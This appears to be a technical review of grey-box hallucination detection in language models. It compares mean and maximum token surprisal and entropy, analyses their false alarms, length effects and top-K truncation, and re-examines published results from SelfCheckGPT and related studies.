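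Yeh and colleagues found that the scores often flag correct names. In one example, a method called Focus, which adds up surprisal and entropy for keywords only, highlighted "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", though both were correct. The researchers sorted the false alarms by type of name and position in the sentence but not by how rare the name was, so we can't tell from their data how much rarity contributes.

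Rarity alone shouldn't make a name surprising. If the model has learned that a little-known person taught Duval, it gives that name a high probability in a sentence about Duval's teacher, even if the name rarely appears elsewhere. But a rare name has fewer mentions in the training data, so the model is more likely to have learned the fact only partly. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to the right year and 0.05 to each of 14 others. Greedy decoding writes the right year, with a surprisal of 1.20 and an entropy of 2.46, the same entropy as about 12 equally likely years. A detector would probably flag the year, which would count as a false alarm. The flag has some justification, though, since random sampling from the same distribution would give a wrong year 70% of the time.

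Other false alarms occur when several continuations are correct. If Duval taught five painters and the model has learned all five names, a sentence that lists them can begin with any of the five. If the names are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2 and a surprisal of 1.61, though all are correct. This is the harmless kind of uncertainty in Xiao and Wang's split, and it occurs wherever a text picks one example out of several.

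When a proxy model supplies the probabilities, it may also have learned fewer facts than the model that wrote the text. ChatGPT could have learned a birthplace that an 8-billion-parameter model did not, and the smaller model would then give a low probability to a correct answer. Yeh and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 performed about the same as the 8-billion one (57.4% against 56.8%).

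### False names that look ordinary

Position in the sentence also affects which errors the scores miss. In HalluEntity, the hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words. Surprisal tended to fall as the sentence went on, so it raised the most false alarms at the start and missed the most errors at the end.

In an example from Yeh and colleagues about the footballer Fernandinho, surprisal was higher on the opening words, "Fernandinho began", than on the hallucinated ending, "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". The text had already wrongly called the team a Ukrainian club. After that, Shakhtar Donetsk is one of the more obvious names to write, so the second error is not very surprising.

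A false statement can also be easy to predict because people often make it. A model learns to predict the text it is trained on, so a false claim repeated in many texts gets a high probability, just as a well-known fact does. A strong association may have the same effect. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 0.9 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Canberra". The entropy is then 0.33, and the confidence score from *The First Token Knows* is 0.93 out of 1. If the two probabilities were swapped, the model would correctly answer "Canberra", but the surprisal, entropy and confidence score would be the same. No rule for combining token probabilities can therefore distinguish the two cases.

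*The First Token Knows* lists such high-confidence falsehoods as a limit of the method but doesn't test how common they are. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. They had GPT-3 answer about 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and NQ-open and labelled the answers by hand. On HotpotQA, the average log-probability was −0.128 for correct answers and −0.280 for wrong ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.76. The figure for wrong answers is lower, but still far above the 0.04 of the guessed birth year. Part of that gap is probably due to averaging, which dilutes the effect of a single low-probability token.

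Joo and colleagues then asked each question again, but began the model's answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the phrase, 33% to 46% of the wrong answers on HotpotQA and 41% to 48% on NQ-open stayed at least partly the same. A guess from a flat distribution should change easily when the prompt changes, so many of these errors probably came from distributions that favoured one wrong answer. Most wrong answers to questions about numbers did change, which fits the idea that a model without the right figure doesn't strongly favour any one number.

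Drawing more samples doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Obeso and colleagues sampled ten alternative continuations at each entity in long answers and measured how much their meanings differed. On LongFact, this measure had an AUROC of 71.9% for the smaller model, below the 76.0% for maximum surprisal. For the larger model, its AUROC was 71.4%, about the same as for maximum entropy. If the model produces the same false name nearly every time, the samples agree and the name looks reliable.

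A simple classifier that uses the model's internal states did considerably better on the same entities, with 85.4% and 86.7%. Noisy labels therefore can't fully explain why the probabilities did worse, although the classifier was trained on labels made by the same process and may have learned some of that process's biases. The classifier also needs access to the internal states, which a grey-box method doesn't have.

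## Scoring a text by its least probable or highest-entropy token

The two usual ways to score a text by its most extreme token are to take the minimum token probability or the highest token entropy. If a 200-token answer contains one guessed year, the average over all tokens is still ordinary because the other 199 outweigh the year. The minimum probability or highest entropy depends only on the year, provided no other token is more extreme.

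### The algorithms and the position they return

The minimum token probability takes one pass through the text. The software starts from 1 and reads the probability of each written token in turn. Whenever it finds a lower value than the stored one, it stores the new value and the token's position. At the end it returns both:

$$p_{\min} = \min_{t} p_t, \qquad t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} p_t$$

In "The painter Duval was born in Lyon in 1874.", the minimum token probability is 0.04, at position 9, which is the year. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use this minimum as a confidence score for a whole response, since it already lies between 0 and 1. They note that a single maximum surprisal value is harder to interpret because it has no upper limit. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) calls the minimum "Min-P", which is easy to confuse with min-p sampling,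 a decoding rule that discards unlikely tokens before drawing one.

For the highest token entropy, the software computes the entropy $H_t$ at each position and keeps the largest value and its place:

$$H_{\max} = \max_{t} H_t, \qquad t^{\dagger} = \arg\max_{t} H_t$$

Neither score requires any extra text, and the software can update both while the model is still generating its output. With each new token, the minimum probability either falls or stays the same, and the maximum entropy either rises or stays the same.

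The position of the selected token shows a reader where to check. If "1874" is highlighted in a long biography, the reader can look up that year, whereas a mean surprisal of 0.25 would leave the whole text to check. The software should highlight the whole word or number, because a token may be only a fragment, such as "onn" or "74". With entropy, the highlight may seem misplaced, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all the candidates at that position, and the word that was written may have been far more probable than any other.

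Galileo's *Uncertainty*, a documentation page for commercial software that evaluates AI applications, defines the uncertainty of a response as the highest uncertainty of any token in it. The page gives no formula for the token score. It says the metric measures how much the model is "deciding randomly" between continuations, which sounds like entropy, but it describes the calculation as measuring the model's confidence in each token, which sounds like surprisal. It also advises users to look at where uncertainty spikes and to set thresholds for flagging or rejecting responses.

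### Where surprisal and entropy disagree

Under greedy decoding, as noted earlier, the surprisal of the written token never exceeds the entropy at its position. The proof takes two lines:

$$-\ln p_t(v) \ge s_t \quad \text{for every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

$$H_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\bigl(-\ln p_t(v)\bigr) \;\ge\; s_t \sum_{v} p_t(v) = s_t$$

The entropy at a position equals the surprisal of the most probable token only when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely, as with the 25 birth years. Otherwise the entropy is larger. The highest entropy in a greedily decoded text is therefore at least as large as the maximum surprisal, though the two may occur at different positions.

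How far the entropy exceeds the surprisal depends on how the model spreads the rest of the probability. Here are two invented positions where greedy decoding writes one of the most probable tokens:

| Candidates | Surprisal of the written token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One at 0.6, forty at 0.01 each | 0.51 | 2.15 |

Surprisal is higher at the position with two candidates, but entropy is higher at the one with 41. Suppose the candidates are rival facts, only one of them is true, and the model's probabilities are accurate. The written token is then wrong 50% of the time with two candidates and 40% of the time with 41, so surprisal ranks the positions correctly. Under these conditions the chance of an error is always $1 - p_t$, and entropy adds only information about how the remaining probability is divided. But the probabilities may be inaccurate, and a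 long list of weak alternatives could itself be a sign that the model lacks the fact. Neither score was consistently better in the tests by Obeso and colleagues.

Random sampling can break the inequality. In the earlier example, the candidate years had probabilities of 0.9, 0.04 and, for six others, 0.01 each, and the entropy was 0.50. If a text contains ten such positions, there is a 65% chance that sampling picks a less probable candidate at least once. The maximum surprisal is then at least 3.22, while the highest entropy is 0.50 either way.

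In that situation the surprisal is probably the more useful warning, because the text now contains a year that the model gave a low probability. Entropy has the advantage that it doesn't depend on which token was sampled. Two samples that share their first 20 tokens have the same entropy at position 21 but may have very different surprisals there.

Sampling at a low temperature makes these unlikely draws rarer without changing their reported surprisal. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities for temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. At temperature 0.5, the chance of drawing anything but the most likely year falls from 10% to 0.27%, but the second most likely year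 still has a reported probability of 0.04 when it appears. A threshold chosen on text sampled at one temperature may therefore give a different rate of false alarms at another.

### Longer texts have more chances of a low value

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the tokens in correct text falls below some probability threshold, and that the tokens are independent of each other. A correct text of $T$ tokens stays clear of the threshold only if every one of its tokens does, which has probability $(1-q)^T$. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

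$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1-q)^{T}$$

With $q$ at 1%, this gives:

| Tokens in the correct text | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

The same formula applies to the highest entropy if $q$ is the share of correct tokens whose entropy lies above a threshold.

The threshold also separates wrong texts from correct ones less well as length grows. Suppose a wrong text has one false token, which falls below the threshold 80% of the time, and is otherwise like a correct text. At ten tokens, the detector flags 82% of wrong texts and 9.6% of correct ones. At 200 tokens, it flags 97% of wrong texts and 86.6% of correct ones. Length therefore weakens the minimum as well as the mean, because a long correct text is also likely to contain a token below the threshold.

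To keep the false-alarm rate at a fixed level $\alpha$, the threshold has to get stricter as the text gets longer. Solving the formula for the allowed share of low tokens gives

$$q_T = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/T}$$

For a false-alarm rate of 10%, about one correct token in 95 can fall below the threshold in a ten-token text, but only about one in 1,900 in a 200-token text. The 200-token threshold is hard to estimate because only about five tokens in a calibration set of 10,000 correct tokens would lie below it.

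A stricter threshold also misses milder uncertainty. Suppose the surprisals of correct tokens have an exponential tail, so that each further unit of surprisal cuts the share of tokens above it by the same factor. If the threshold for ten-token texts is a probability of 0.04, the threshold for 200-token texts is about 0.005. The guessed birth year, at 0.04, would just reach the threshold in a sentence but not in a page-long biography. No single cutoff suits both lengths, and Galileo's advice to set thresholds doesn't include an adjustment for length. One way to keep the lengths comparable is to score each sentence separately and average the sentence scores.

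Assuming independence simplifies the formula but ignores at least two effects. First, low values can cluster, as when an odd phrase makes several tokens in a row unlikely. If 1% of tokens are low but they always come in runs of four, a correct 200-token text contains one about 39% of the time, compared with 87% under independence. Second, correct texts differ in how many low tokens they have. If half of them have none and the other half have 2%, then 49% of correct 200-token texts contain a low token, and all the false alarms come from the texts with 2%.

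Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, checked the independence assumption on answers to eight sets of questions. Within an answer, the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's had a median of 0.061, and in 15.8% of the answers its absolute value was above 0.3. The low median is weak evidence for independence, because in a ten-token answer a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. The measure also compares tokens only within one text, so it can't show whether some texts have more high-entropy tokens than others.

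The share of low-probability tokens can also change along the text. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that average log-probability rises with position, by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. If low values become rarer in the same way, the last 100 tokens of an answer add less risk of a false alarm than the first 100, so the percentages in the table are only rough. But even if tokens aren't independent, adding more of them can't lower the risk, because it can never raise the text's minimum probability.

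Villani and colleagues study a score that combines the mean entropy with the highest entropy. They prove that its false alarms become exponentially rarer as texts get longer. The proof requires a cutoff for the highest entropy that lies above every entropy a correct text can produce, so that only the mean can cause a false alarm. Real correct text contains some very uncertain positions, so the cutoff would have to be very high, and few errors would have entropy above it.

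Part of the length effect may be justified, since a longer answer makes more claims and has more chances to get one wrong. In the same experiments, the number of tokens alone predicted wrong answers with a median AUROC of 0.562, slightly better than guessing. Removing all influence of length would discard that small signal. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which aims for scores that don't vary with length, therefore examines how output quality changes with length in translation, summarization and question answering.

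### Harmless tokens that set the score

The formula treats low values in correct text as random, but many have identifiable causes. Some tokens are surprising because they belong to names or numbers the model hasn't learned, as described in the previous section. Others are surprising because the text could have continued in many acceptable ways.

The start of a sentence is one such place. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to score larger models' long solutions to maths problems. In four examples they print, a step opens with "But" or "Wait", and that word has a surprisal between 5.48 and 6.69, or a probability between about 0.004 and 0.001. The guessed birth year had a much higher probability, 0.04. They attribute the low probabilities to branching, since the first word of a step often decides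 which way the reasoning goes. The examples may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and the scoring model hadn't written the text.

One improbable token of this kind also hides any less improbable one. If an answer contains a "But" with a surprisal of 5.48 and a guessed year at 3.22, the maximum surprisal is 5.48, and it would be the same if the model were certain of the year. The position of the maximum directs the reader to "But" instead of the error.

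Wang and colleagues wanted a better average for choosing training data, and one of their remedies is to leave out the first token of every step. The same could be done when taking the minimum, but this would miss a false name that opens a sentence. It also wouldn't always be enough. Two of the four examples begin with "But again", and "again" is more surprising than the guessed year in both, with a surprisal of 4.38 in one and 3.56 in the other.

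The evidence is less clear for the start of an answer. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* found that models are unusually confident in their initial tokens because training text contains many stock openings, such as "To solve this problem". However, Moslonka and colleagues warn that style and sentence formulation cause false alarms, which they saw more often near the start of the output. Both findings may be right, since the two studies used different models and tasks, and a stock opening is predictable only when the model has one for that kind of question.

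Free word choice, as with the 25 suitable adjectives mentioned earlier, has a similar effect in the middle of a sentence. Alternative spellings can also divide the probability. A model may give nearly all its probability to the name of the composer of *Swan Lake* but split it between "Tchaikovsky", "Chaikovsky" and "Tschaikowsky". The first token of the name then has a high surprisal even though all three spellings refer to the same person.

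Tokenisation can also cause low probabilities that have nothing to do with the facts. Many tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. If a prompt already ends in a space, the next word has to begin without one, and its first token may be one that rarely appears in that position in the training text. Smoothing over neighbouring tokens would reduce the effect of an isolated value like this, but it would do the same to a guessed year that occupies a single token.

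### Entropy from a short list of candidates

An interface that returns only the $K$ most likely candidates, such as OpenAI's with its limit of 20, allows only an estimate of the entropy. Moslonka and colleagues simply sum over the candidates they get. Writing $p_{(k)}$ for the probability of the $k$-th most likely token, their estimate is

$$\tilde{H}_K = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{(k)} \ln p_{(k)}$$

(They use base 2, which changes only the unit.) The sum omits every token ranked below $K$. The alternative described earlier rescales the $K$ probabilities first. With either method, the result can't exceed $\ln K$ when $K$ is at least 3, so the maximum with 20 candidates is 3.00 nats.

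For the highest token entropy, the loss is worst where the score matters most. The table shows positions where the model spreads its probability evenly over more and more candidates, and the interface returns the top 20:

| Equally likely candidates | Full entropy | Top 20, summed | Top 20, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 25 | 3.22 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.92 | 3.00 |
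| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.14 | 3.00 |

The plain sum eventually falls as uncertainty rises, because the 20 returned candidates hold less and less of the probability. A position with 1,000 equally likely candidates would look almost certain, and the algorithm would return some other position as the most uncertain. Rescaling avoids this reversal but gives 25 equally likely candidates the same entropy as 1,000. Distributions this flat are probably rare in real text, but a milder form of the distortion occurs wherever much of the probability lies outside the top 20.

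Truncation can also break the inequality between surprisal and entropy under greedy decoding. If the interface returns only five of the 25 birth years, the sum is 0.64 and the rescaled entropy is 1.61, both below the written year's surprisal of 3.22.

The missing part has limits that a user can calculate. Let $Q$ be the probability that the returned candidates leave unaccounted for, and $N$ the number of tokens that could have been written. Moslonka and colleagues get an upper limit by assuming that $Q$ is spread evenly over the remaining $N-K$ tokens. A lower limit follows from the fact that none of the missing tokens can be more likely than the last one on the list:

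$$\tilde{H}_K - Q\ln p_{(K)} \;\le\; H \;\le\; \tilde{H}_K - Q\ln\frac{Q}{N-K}$$

For the 25 years and a list of 20, $Q$ is 0.2. If the software samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, the entropy is between 3.22 and 3.58. With a full vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the upper limit rises to 5.25. The lower limit is exact here because the years are equally likely. In general, the lower limit is still a better estimate than the plain sum, and it never falls just because probability has moved off the list.

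At most positions the correction is tiny. In 180,000 tokens written by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, Moslonka and colleagues found that the median probability $Q$ left outside the ten most likely candidates was less than 0.0001. If sampling is limited to 50 tokens, leaving out that much probability lowers the entropy by at most about 0.001. But the highest token entropy depends on the least typical token in the text, which the median doesn't describe, so it is worth checking $Q$ at every position before taking the maximum. A large $Q$ means that the entropy is unreliable there, but also that the model had many other candidates, which is what the score is meant to detect.

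## Tests that compare the average with the extreme

Dilution and text length are reasons to expect the average to work better on some texts and the most extreme token on others. Testing this requires labelled texts, the average and the extreme for each text, and token probabilities from the model that wrote it. Manakul and colleagues had all three when they tested SelfCheckGPT, their detection method based on repeated sampling. They used the four standard scores only as baselines, but their results are still a good place to start.

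### GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues drew 238 entries at random from WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies. They sampled only from the longest fifth of the paragraphs, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 then wrote a passage about each subject, using beam search at a temperature of 0. The passages average 185 tokens, or about eight sentences of 23 tokens each.

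Annotators judged 516 of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 631 partly wrong but on topic (a minor error), and 761 entirely made up (a major error). Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and when they disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.748 for separating accurate from inaccurate sentences and 0.595 for all three labels. The annotators therefore agreed less about whether an error was minor or major than about whether a sentence was accurate.

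The scores were tested on three tasks: finding every sentence with an error, finding the accurate sentences, and, hardest, finding only the sentences with major errors. For the third task, 32 passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented were removed, and sentences with minor errors counted as negatives, along with the accurate ones.

| AUC-PR | Any error | Major errors only | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
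| Guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 |
| Mean surprisal | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 |
| Maximum surprisal | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 |
| Mean entropy | 80.73 | 37.09 | 52.07 |
| Highest entropy | 85.75 | 32.43 | 50.27 |

Maximum surprisal is the best of the four at finding sentences with any error. It covers 54% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, compared with 38% for the mean. The mean is ahead on the other two tasks, by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Entropy shows the same reversal, so the cause is probably how the scores combine tokens.

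Manakul and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, but the task definitions suggest a reason. The Duval sentence with a wrong year would count as a minor error. Its mean surprisal is 0.457 and its maximum is 3.22. A sentence that the model made up entirely could have six tokens with a probability of 0.3 and four with 0.9. Its mean would be higher, at 0.76, but its maximum would be only 1.20, so it would rank as riskier than the Duval sentence by the mean and less risky by the maximum. In the first task the order makes no difference, because both sentences count as errors. In the harder task only the made-up sentence counts, so the maximum ranks the two in the wrong order.

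The last column uses the same ranking in reverse. Because AUC-PR gives the top of a ranking the most weight, the area now depends mostly on whether the lowest-scored sentences are true. Together, the first and last columns suggest that the maximum is more accurate among the riskiest sentences and the mean among the safest. An editor with time to check the 100 riskiest sentences would want the maximum, while one who hopes to publish the 100 safest unchecked would want the mean. Under the maximum, a rare but correct surname is enough to push a true sentence out of the safest group, whereas one unusual word in 23 has little effect on the mean.

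Gaps of three or four points call for some caution because the paper reports no error margins, sentences from the same passage are not independent, and the harder task depends on the distinction between minor and major errors, which is less reliable. Nearly all the passages are also about people, and most errors about people involve dates, places and jobs.

### Ranking whole passages

Manakul and colleagues also checked how well each score ranks whole passages. The human score of a passage is the average of its sentence labels, with 0 for accurate, 0.5 for a minor error and 1 for a major one. They computed the correlation between the human scores and the detector's scores and multiplied it by 100.

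| Correlation with human scores | Pearson | Spearman (rank order) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 57.04 | 53.93 |
| Maximum surprisal | 57.83 | 55.69 |
| Mean entropy | 55.52 | 50.87 |
| Highest entropy | 52.48 | 49.55 |

For surprisal, the mean and the maximum perform almost equally well here, and for entropy the mean is slightly better. The researchers computed the "maximum" in this table by taking the maximum within each sentence and averaging those maxima over the passage, so it isn't the value of the most surprising token in the passage. They computed the mean over all the tokens at once.

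Averaging the sentence maxima lets the score grow with the number of flawed sentences, as the human score does. Suppose a passage has eight sentences, and the maximum surprisal is 3.22 in a sentence with a guessed year and 0.51 in any other. The average of the sentence maxima is 0.85 with one guessed year and 1.87 with four, while the maximum over the whole passage is 3.22 in both cases. The good result therefore supports the hybrid and is not evidence for scoring a 185-token passage by its single most surprising token.

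### Probabilities from another model

Many commercial systems return no probabilities, so Manakul and colleagues also had nine open models act as proxies and score GPT-3's text. The 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, gave these results on the sentences:

| AUC-PR with LLaMA 30B | Any error | Major errors only | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 75.43 | 30.32 | 41.29 |
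| Maximum surprisal | 74.01 | 27.14 | 31.08 |
| Mean entropy | 80.80 | 39.01 | 42.97 |
| Highest entropy | 80.92 | 37.32 | 37.90 |

With LLaMA as a proxy for GPT-3, maximum surprisal goes from the best score for finding errors to the worst, and barely beats guessing. Entropy does better than surprisal in every column, the opposite of the result with GPT-3's own probabilities. Manakul and colleagues take this as a sign that entropy's richer information helps and that GPT-3's five candidates per position were too few to show it. They may be right, but the proxy's surprisal also depends on the word GPT-3 wrote, which LLaMA might never have chosen, while entropy depends only on LLaMA's own distribution at that point in the text.

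On whole passages the effect was much stronger. These are the Pearson correlations with the human scores for six of the nine proxies, with GPT-3 for comparison:

| Source of the probabilities | Mean surprisal | Maximum surprisal | Mean entropy | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 57.04 | 57.83 | 55.52 | 52.48 |
| LLaMA 30B | 21.72 | −22.83 | 33.80 | 35.57 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.33 | −34.93 | 29.43 | 32.07 |
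| LLaMA 7B | −2.71 | −42.57 | 19.44 | 22.10 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | −31.79 | −47.96 | 5.41 | 5.97 |
| OPT 30B | −32.07 | −49.51 | −0.43 | 1.63 |
| GPT-J 6B | −38.80 | −51.23 | −2.50 | −2.14 |

A negative correlation means that the passages with more errors had lower scores. With every proxy, the accurate biographies contained the more surprising tokens.

For GPT-NeoX and OPT, Manakul and colleagues suggest that models generate text in different ways, so one model can assign a low probability even to a common word in another's text. This explains why a proxy's scores are noisy. But noise alone would pull the correlation towards zero, and −51 is far below zero.

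A more specific explanation may be that the proxy hasn't learned some facts that GPT-3 has. If GPT-3 has learned where and when a person was born, it writes an exact village and date, and a weaker model that never learned them assigns both a low probability. If GPT-3 has learned nothing about the person, it may well write that he was born in London and studied law, which almost any model could easily predict. The maximum surprisal would then be higher for true details than for invented ones. Entropy would be less affected, since it doesn't depend on which town GPT-3 picked.

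The three LLaMA models fit this account, because the correlation becomes less negative as the proxy grows and presumably learns more facts. The OPT models don't, because their correlation becomes more negative, from −39.22 for the smallest, with 125 million parameters, to −50.15 for the one with 13 billion. Size also made little difference when Yeh and colleagues scored ChatGPT's biographies with Llama 3. The paper doesn't test the idea.

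Reversing the sign would make GPT-J's maximum surprisal a fairly good detector, nearly as strong as GPT-3's. But only labelled passages could have shown that the sign needed reversing, and the same reversal would have made detection with GPT-3's own probabilities much worse.

### The rarest word in twenty samples

SelfCheckGPT also compares the average with the extreme. For each passage, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 20 more on the same subject at temperature 1. One variant of the method estimates a token's probability as its share of all the tokens in the 20 samples and the original passage, so it needs no probabilities from GPT-3. It scores each sentence by the surprisal of its rarest token.

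The 21 passages contain roughly 3,900 tokens. A birth year that occurs only once has a probability of about 1 in 3,900 and a surprisal of 8.27. If all 21 passages give the same year, the surprisal falls to 5.22. The difference is $\ln 21$, about 3.04, regardless of the length of the passages. A year therefore gets a higher score if GPT-3 generates a different one in each passage than if it repeats the same one.

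This variant works better with the extreme token score than with the average, which mostly reflects how many common words a sentence contains. At finding accurate sentences, the average got an AUC-PR of 41.76, while the score of the rarest token got 58.47. At finding any error, the average got 81.52 and the rarest token got 85.63.

The researchers then counted sequences of two to five tokens, which brings in some context, and the results became more like those from GPT-3's own probabilities. With sequences of five, the extreme was only 0.7 points ahead of the average at finding any error and 6.1 points behind at finding major ones. The paper's conclusion that the least likely token works better than the average is right for single tokens, but for longer sequences the better measure depends on the task.

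The other variants compare meanings. One uses BERTScore to measure how similar a sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. Another uses multiple-choice questions about the sentence to check whether the samples lead to the same answers. A third uses a small natural language inference model to judge whether a sample contradicts the sentence, and the last uses ChatGPT to judge whether each sample supports it.

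| SelfCheckGPT variant | Any error | Major errors only | Accurate sentences | Passages (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| Rarest token | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| Contradiction check | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Asking ChatGPT | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

Asking ChatGPT whether the texts agree beat maximum surprisal by 5.9 points at finding any error, and it beat mean surprisal by 14.3 and 13.1 points on the other two tasks. But maximum surprisal beat the first three variants at finding any error, without requiring extra text, and mean surprisal beat two of them at finding accurate sentences. Only the two variants that judge whether the texts agree gave strong results, which suggests that how the samples are compared matters more than having them.

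Asking a large model is also expensive. Checking every sentence against 20 samples took 38,160 questions, which Manakul and colleagues estimate at about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3 at the prices of the time. With only four samples the passage correlation was still 76.47, so much of the cost may be avoidable. The researchers suggest that the contradiction check could be the most practical variant, because it comes close to ChatGPT's results with less computation.

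### Answers about images

Li, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the same four scores to models that answer questions about images. They tested MiniGPT-4v and four versions of LLaVA, all open models with at most 13 billion parameters. They used two sets of texts, M-HalDetect, which contains answers to about 3,000 questions on 764 images, and IHAD, which they created themselves. For IHAD, LLaVA-v1.5-7b described 500 images, and people labelled every sentence of the descriptions.

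Averaged over the five models, the AUC-PR for each score was:

| Texts | Guessing | Mean surprisal | Maximum surprisal | Mean entropy | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect, sentences | 29.29 | 37.44 | 35.02 | 35.71 | 34.43 |
| IHAD, sentences | 35.71 | 46.71 | 43.05 | 43.65 | 43.85 |
| M-HalDetect, whole answers | 64.05 | 74.10 | 70.45 | 68.64 | 73.95 |
| IHAD, whole descriptions | 83.00 | 87.41 | 88.81 | 86.79 | 87.79 |

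On single sentences, mean surprisal outperformed the maximum in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, the opposite of the GPT-3 result for sentences with any error. For whole descriptions from IHAD, Li and colleagues took the maximum over all the tokens of the passage. This maximum outperformed the mean with all four LLaVA models and did slightly worse with MiniGPT-4v.

Most of these comparisons are proxy tests, in which a model assigns probabilities to text it did not write. Maximum surprisal did very badly in this setting on GPT-3's biographies. None of the five models had written the M-HalDetect answers, and only LLaVA-v1.5-7b had written the IHAD descriptions. When LLaVA scored its own descriptions, the mean and maximum were nearly tied on sentences (42.35 and 41.89), and the maximum was ahead on whole descriptions (89.40 to 87.50). Li and colleagues conclude that the detectors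 are insensitive to who wrote the text, but they base this on a comparison of two different datasets, which could easily have hidden a real effect.

In a small experiment in their appendix, Li and colleagues isolated the problem of unimportant tokens. Each answer to questions such as whether there is a chair in the picture was a single token, "Yes" or "No", so its mean and maximum surprisal were the same. On the hardest question set, this surprisal reached an AUC-PR between 77 and 92, depending on the model, compared with 48.73 for guessing. They then added a full stop to every answer.

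| Hardest yes-or-no questions | No full stop | Mean, with full stop | Maximum, with full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4v | 77.43 | 55.87 | 32.28 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 86.82 | 58.53 | 36.48 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-vicuna-7b | 91.80 | 54.27 | 32.11 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-mistral-7b | 92.04 | 81.70 | 41.78 |

For an answer token followed by a full stop, the mean includes half the answer's surprisal, but it still lost most of its advantage with three of the four models. The maximum depends only on the full stop whenever the full stop is less probable than the answer.

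The maximum scores far below the baseline, although Li and colleagues describe the two as nearly equal. A ranking that placed every right answer above every wrong one would score about 30 on this data, so the rankings for MiniGPT-4v and LLaVA-v1.6-vicuna are almost completely reversed. That could happen if the full stop was consistently more surprising after right answers than after wrong ones. For example, a model that usually continues a correct "No" with a comma and an explanation would give a full stop there a low probability. The paper doesn't examine this, and a calculation error is another possible cause.

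### Short answers and arithmetic

Bouchard and Chauhan compared the minimum token probability with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks answers exactly as mean surprisal does. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and used Gemini's own token probabilities. They left their other model, GPT-3.5, out of this comparison because it returned no token probabilities.

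Their main table reports the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at a single threshold. They chose the threshold on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. Unlike most of the papers, this one counts correct answers as the positives.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Better of the two | Its F1 | Best F1 from 15 extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
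| CSQA | Multiple choice, common sense | Minimum | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AI2-ARC | Multiple choice, science | Minimum | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open | Open questions | Minimum | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | Open questions | Minimum | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | Geometric mean | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | Geometric mean | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The minimum does better than the mean on all four benchmarks where the answer is a fact or a choice, but worse on both arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K the minimum was far behind the better detectors, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that it ranked near the bottom by AUROC, although it excelled on NQ-Open.

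If Gemini wrote out its working before giving the number, harmless low probabilities at the start of reasoning steps, like those in the examples from Wang and colleagues, would explain this. A short factual answer has few reasoning steps, so its least probable token more often belongs to the fact itself. The paper doesn't give the length of the answers, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

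The size of the advantage is also unclear, because the table gives only the winner's F1. On multiple-choice questions it could be close to zero, since both summaries give the same value for a single-letter answer. The winning F1 scores can also look better than they are. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would already give an F1 of 0.82, against 0.86 for the geometric mean. On NQ-Open, where Gemini was right 28% of the time, accepting every answer gives 0.44 and the minimum gives 0.56.

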